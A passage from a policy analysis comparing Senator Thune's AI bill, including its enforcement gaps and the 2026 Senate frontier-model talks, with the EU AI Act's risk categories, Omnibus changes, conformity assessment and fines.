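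The Secretary's power to investigate is also limited. The 2024 text printed by the U.S. Senate does not authorise the Secretary to demand documents or enter premises. It also states that nothing in the enforcement section requires the deployer of a critical-impact system to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information. A utility deploying such a system could try to withhold its test logs on this ground. If the Attorney General sued, the government could use ordinary court procedures to obtain documents, but it would need some evidence before suing. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that companies routinely give sensitive information to government agencies, and proposed requiring disclosure whenever the information was necessary to meet the bill's requirements.

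### Developers, private lawsuits and state law

The 2024 text adds developers of critical-impact systems to the list of organisations against which the Secretary must act, but the clauses on penalties and bans still cover only deployers. The main remedy left against developers is an injunction. Because the 2024 text repeats the developer's disclosure duty in section 207, the Attorney General could ask a court to make a developer give a utility the information it needs.

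The penalty clause doesn't list developers of high-impact systems. If a vendor refuses to tell an employer what data it used to train a résumé screener, the employer may be unable to complete its report and could face a penalty, while the vendor would not. The employer's best protection would be a contract that requires the vendor to cooperate. A similar gap weakens the separate rule on AI-generated content. The Secretary may take enforcement action against an online platform that fails to notify its users, but the penalty clause doesn't mention platforms.

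Neither text gives private individuals a right to sue. An applicant could not seek damages because an employer never filed a report, although existing discrimination law would still apply if the AI screener was biased. Neither text expressly overrides state law. A state could therefore require employers to tell applicants about AI or have an outsider audit it, and an employer that broke those rules could not defend itself by showing that it had complied with the federal bill. Courts sometimes hold that a federal law displaces a conflicting state law even without an express provision, but here a company could usually obey both.

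### Was the bill too weak or too strong?

The institute's proposals assume that the government must be able to act before an AI system does harm. Adam Thierer, whose views the R Street Institute published, preferred to rely on existing agencies and courts to deal with harms as they arose in each field. He called the bill more flexible than its rivals and a possible basis for a "workable compromise", but noted that it was still "an expansion of federal AI regulation".

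Thierer's argument is strongest for the lower tier, where anti-discrimination law already lets victims sue. The usual objection is that people can't sue if they don't know an algorithm rejected them, but the bill would have done little to inform them, because its reports would have gone to the Secretary. The argument is weaker for the power grid, because compensation after a blackout can't help the people who died in it.

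Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, was much more hostile. In his opening statement on the day the committee approved the bill, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused his colleagues of following Europe towards "heavy-handed AI regulation". He argued that large AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to get rules that protect them from competitors. Cruz was attacking many of the AI bills before the committee and did not name Thune's. But a newsletter from the consultancy FGS Global listed it among the bills approved that day, and reported that he would oppose them on the Senate floor unless the sponsors amended them. His opposition mattered because few working days remained that year, and the Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse.

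Cruz had a point about competition, because neither tier exempts small companies and paperwork costs them proportionately more. However, a start-up that only builds models would have had to do little more than share information with its customers. It would not have needed permission to enter the market, and permission requirements are the rules that best protect established companies.

Supporters considered the limited enforcement a strength. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation said that the bill ensured accountability "while leaving room for innovation". But accountability depends on the Secretary finding violations, and the bill provides few ways to find them. Thune still favoured a "light touch" in September 2026, Kight and colleagues reported, although by then he also saw "potential consequential risks" in AI.

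### The 2026 talks on frontier models

By then, Thune was negotiating a new bill with Klobuchar and with Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee. In 2024 Cruz had dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical". Two years later, he wrote that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

The reported terms of the draft Senate AI bill were very different from those of Thune's earlier bill, though news reports sometimes described the draft as a plan to reintroduce it. The reported terms covered the most capable models, made by companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not mention the high-impact or critical-impact tiers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters' reporting, which relied on Senate aides and other people familiar with the talks. Nobody had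 published a text of the draft by 14 September.

| | 2024 text of S. 3312 | Terms reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Deployers of AI for listed uses | Developers of the most capable models |
| Main duty | File reports, assess risks and certify | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (a "duty of care") |
| Power to stop a system | A ban after an intentional violation, or a court injunction | A possible power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court |
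| State AI laws | Not overridden | Overridden |

The possible power to block models is the largest change from the earlier bill. The senators had not agreed how much power to give the government. They were also considering letting the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Companies would still choose their own precautions but would have to be ready to defend them.

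In an interview with Kight on 23 September, Thune described two disagreements with Democrats. One was that Democrats wanted to require testing of models before release, which his draft left optional. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. If testing is optional, the companies whose models most need it may be the least likely to volunteer.

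The other disagreement was about whether the Commerce Department could make binding rules on AI. Maria Cantwell wanted it to have that authority, while Thune worried about giving the executive branch too much power. His earlier bill had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding standards, but only for the upper tier and under detailed conditions. A general power to make rules for frontier models could be much broader. Without that power, though, a duty of care might remain vague until courts had decided several cases, possibly including one about a catastrophe.

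President Trump, who had called fears about AI safety a "hoax", was another obstacle. Thune told Kight that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails and seemed to prefer that companies find their own ways to secure their systems. Thune said that "the threats are real", but accused some people of "fear mongering".

A coalition that included the Future of Life Institute called for stronger rules in a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. It also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, a request that conflicted with the reported draft.

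On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the bill the following week. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September, the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

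Cantwell, whose support Klobuchar had been seeking, had her own frontier AI framework by early October. Londono (2026) reviewed it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' differing rules. Replacing them would give companies a single set of obligations, but states could no longer compensate if the federal rules proved weak.

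## How the tiers compare with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, the day after the Senate Commerce Committee approved Thune's bill. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Thune's bill would also have been binding and, like the Act, regulated AI mainly according to how it is used. The 2023 text printed by the U.S. Senate covers decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", wording very close to a phrase in the EU's 2016 data-protection law.

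### The EU's categories

| EU category | Examples | Main rule | Applies from | Nearest equivalent in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring; live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban | 2 February 2025 | None |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | AI for hiring, lending, policing or power supply; safety parts of products such as medical devices | Requirements for design, testing and oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | Both tiers |
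| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | The notice rule for online platforms |
| General-purpose models | Models that can write, code and translate | Documentation, plus safety duties for the most powerful models | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost no duties | – | Systems outside both tiers |

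A system can fall into more than one category. An employer's interview chatbot is high-risk, and its maker must also ensure that applicants know they are talking to a machine.

The duties for high-risk systems in listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, and the duties for high-risk systems in products by a year, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The Official Journal published the law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. The law also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

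Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A résumé screener that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold unchanged in 2035 without ever meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Thune's bill had no exemption for older systems.

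The EU AI Act and the bill also handled missing standards differently. The EU set a fixed date and had to move it when the standards were late. The bill avoided that problem by requiring certification only after a standard was issued, but it set no deadline for issuing one.

### One high-risk class instead of two tiers

Most of what the bill divided between its two tiers falls into the EU's single high-risk class. The classification rule, in the European Commission's copy of *Article 6*, covers two kinds of AI. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment. The second is AI for the uses listed in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which include hiring, education, credit, public benefits, biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. A résumé screener and a power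 grid controller therefore face broadly the same requirements in the EU, whereas the bill would have required reports on the screener and certification of the controller.

The categories only partly overlap. The bill's lower tier covers housing and insurance of every kind. Annex III covers life and health insurance but not car or home insurance, and it does not list private renting, so a landlord's screening software is high-risk mainly when it assesses creditworthiness. The bill has no equivalent of the EU Act's product route. A surgical robot doesn't decide anyone's access to healthcare, so it would probably have been outside both of the bill's tiers, although the Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices.

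The bigger difference is in how each law excludes harmless software. Under the bill, a system enters a tier only if it meets the risk condition. Under the Act, a system on the Annex III list is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), which is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of four limited things:

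- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

Software that removes duplicate job applications would probably qualify, but a system that profiles people never does. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their job performance.

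The company that makes the system decides whether the exemption applies, which gives it an incentive to understate the danger. The Future of Life Institute worried about the same incentive in the American bill. But the EU Act requires the company to write down its assessment before release, give it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Under the bill, a utility that decided its software was not risky enough for a tier would have left no record for anyone to check. The Omnibus weakened the European safeguard slightly by no longer requiring the company to summarize its reasons when it registers.

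The EU rule resembles the presumption of risk the institute proposed, but it lets a company rebut the presumption, so some harmless software can avoid regulation. It also avoids the bill's problem with rights, because the exemption depends on whether a system poses a significant risk to fundamental rights, regardless of who operates it.

European companies still have to work out what counts as a significant risk. Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

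### The five systems under EU law

The EU AI Act treats a résumé screener as high-risk. Scoring or ranking applicants is profiling, so the exemption from that tier doesn't apply even if a recruiter reads every application. The 2024 text of Thune's bill would have excluded a screener that only ranked people.

Face recognition at a shop door is also high-risk, though EU data-protection law may prevent the shop from using it. That law generally forbids companies to identify people from their faces without explicit consent or another specific legal ground, and few customers would consent to a search for thieves. The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to the shop. Police may still use such a system for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, normally with prior approval from a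 court or independent authority. Article 5 also forbids building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, which could affect the shop's supplier. Thune's bill would not have banned any of these practices.

The grid controller is high-risk under the EU Act because its failure could cause a deadly blackout. Annex III covers AI used as a "safety component" in supplying electricity, and under the Omnibus, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. This largely settled a doubt about the original Act, where an explanatory passage described safety components as ones that infrastructure can function without. Software that actually runs a grid might not have fit that description. A program that only forecasts demand to save money probably isn't high-risk. The Act gives a city-owned utility the same duties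 as a private one, but the bill would not have.

How the EU Act would treat the county's bail software depends on what goes into the score. Article 5 bans using only a profile or personality assessment to predict that someone will commit a crime. A score based only on a defendant's age, neighbourhood and employment would probably be illegal. One that supports a judge's assessment of verifiable facts about the crime would probably be high-risk, and the county would have to comply with the EU Act, although the upper tier of Thune's bill would have exempted it.

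The EU AI Act places duties on the developer of a frontier model regardless of how customers use it. The developer must document the model, help companies that build on it to understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

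This is close to what the Future of Life Institute wanted from Thune, except that the institute's threshold measured capability and the EU's measures computing power. Computing power is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of danger, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission may evaluate these models, demand corrections and impose sanctions. The bill gave the Secretary no comparable role.

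### Who carries the duties

The EU AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical records, and make the system accurate, secure and open to human oversight. A provider that uses poor training data, for example, breaks the Act, whereas the bill's transparency reports did not have to show that a system met any minimum standard.

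The EU AI Act places fewer requirements on deployers than on providers. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to reject job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's full duties, which it may not be able to fulfil. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's original provider to share documentation and technical access with the employer, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Many providers will presumably add that restriction to their terms. If the duty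 to share applies, an original provider that breaks it can be fined, unlike the employer's vendor under Thune's bill.

People affected by a decision also learn more in the EU. Providers must register most Annex III systems in a public database before release. Policing and migration systems go into a restricted section and critical-infrastructure systems into national registers, so the public could look up the résumé screener but not the grid controller. The database doesn't show which private employers use the screener, but an employer must tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that people can also obtain explanations of individual decisions and complain to a national authority. The bill didn't require publication or notice to applicants.

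### Europe also relies on self-assessment

The bill would have let companies certify their own AI systems. *Article 43* of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers of hiring, lending, infrastructure, policing and court systems to assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system, as manufacturers do with toys.

Biometric systems are the main exception to self-assessment in Annex III. A provider may still assess its own biometric system if it has fully applied the official EU standards. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, the provider must use a "notified body", an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For systems intended for the police or immigration authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body. Outside assessors also check many AI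 products under existing product-safety law, but the Omnibus makes clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself require an outside assessment.

The maker of a European grid controller would therefore certify it without outside approval, much as an American utility would have done under the bill. The Act already contains the requirements that the European company would have to meet, whereas an official had yet to write the standards for the bill. Under the Act, a company must certify again if retraining substantially modifies a model, but not if it planned and documented the changes in the first assessment, as it could for monthly retraining. Both texts of the bill left open whether a company must certify again after retraining.

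Like the Secretary under the 2024 text, the Commission could require more independent testing later. It can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses without a new Act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

### Fines and withdrawal from the market

European regulators have much stronger powers once a system is in use. A national authority that finds a system in breach can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, without proving intent. The authority can also order the company to remove the danger if a system meets every requirement but still proves dangerous, a power the Secretary would not have had.

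The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. The Omnibus lets the office enter business premises, copy records and order companies to provide access to their systems. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The 2024 text of Thune's bill gave the Secretary of Commerce no express powers of this kind.

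According to Eduverse, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms for everything except prohibited practices.

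The table compares the maximum fines for two hypothetical companies. The first has a turnover of 10 billion, builds a résumé screener worth 1 million, and uses it to hire staff. It skips the required assessment in the EU and ignores the Secretary's order to file a report in the United States. The second is a start-up with a small turnover and a valuable product.

| Company | EU AI Act | 2024 text, per violation |
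|---|---|---|
| Turnover of 10 billion, product worth 1 million | €300 million (3% of turnover) | $2 million (twice the product's value) |
| Turnover of 2 million, product worth 10 million | €60,000 (3% of turnover) | $20 million (twice the product's value) |

The large company's maximum fine is 150 times higher in the EU, ignoring exchange rates, while the start-up's is more than 300 times higher under the American bill. The bill's formula would have kept fines low for large companies with cheap products, but it could have ruined a small company with a single expensive product. A European authority must consider the seriousness of the breach and the size of the company, but unlike the Secretary, it doesn't have to offer a grace period before imposing a fine.

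### The arguments for each design

If 500 utilities buy the same grid controller, the EU AI Act requires one full assessment, by the company that built it. Thune's bill would have required 500, which is wasteful, and most would have been done by utilities that had to ask the builder how the software works and were badly placed to find design flaws. But a controller that is safe on a modern grid may be dangerous on one with old equipment, and only the utility knows what equipment it has. The bill would have made each utility examine its own installation before switching the system on. The EU Act relies on the utility to follow instructions and monitor the results, and it exempts critical infrastructure from the deployer's assessment of effects on rights.

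Separate tiers also have advantages, since reporting on a résumé screener costs much less than meeting the EU's requirements, and a faulty screener does not cause a city-wide blackout. But one biased screener can reject thousands of people, and a confidential report does little for them. The EU treats the two systems equally, which is expensive but gives job applicants real protection.

Bans make sense for uses that no amount of testing would make acceptable, such as AI made to produce sexual images of children. They are harder to write for technology with both good and bad uses, as the EU Act's exceptions for police face recognition show. Thune's bill banned no use outright, which avoided arguments over what to ban and probably made the bill easier for senators from both parties to support. Cruz's complaint that his colleagues were following Europe applies more to the bill's list of sensitive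 uses than to the duties it attached to them.

The EU's experience gives some support to Thune's warning against rushing into rules. The EU acknowledged in the Omnibus that the Act had produced a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But a major cause was that standards arrived late, and the upper tier of Thune's bill also depended on standards. Even if the bill had become law at the start of 2025, its first standard might not have become binding until the end of 2027 or later, about when the EU's postponed duties for the same kinds of system begin.
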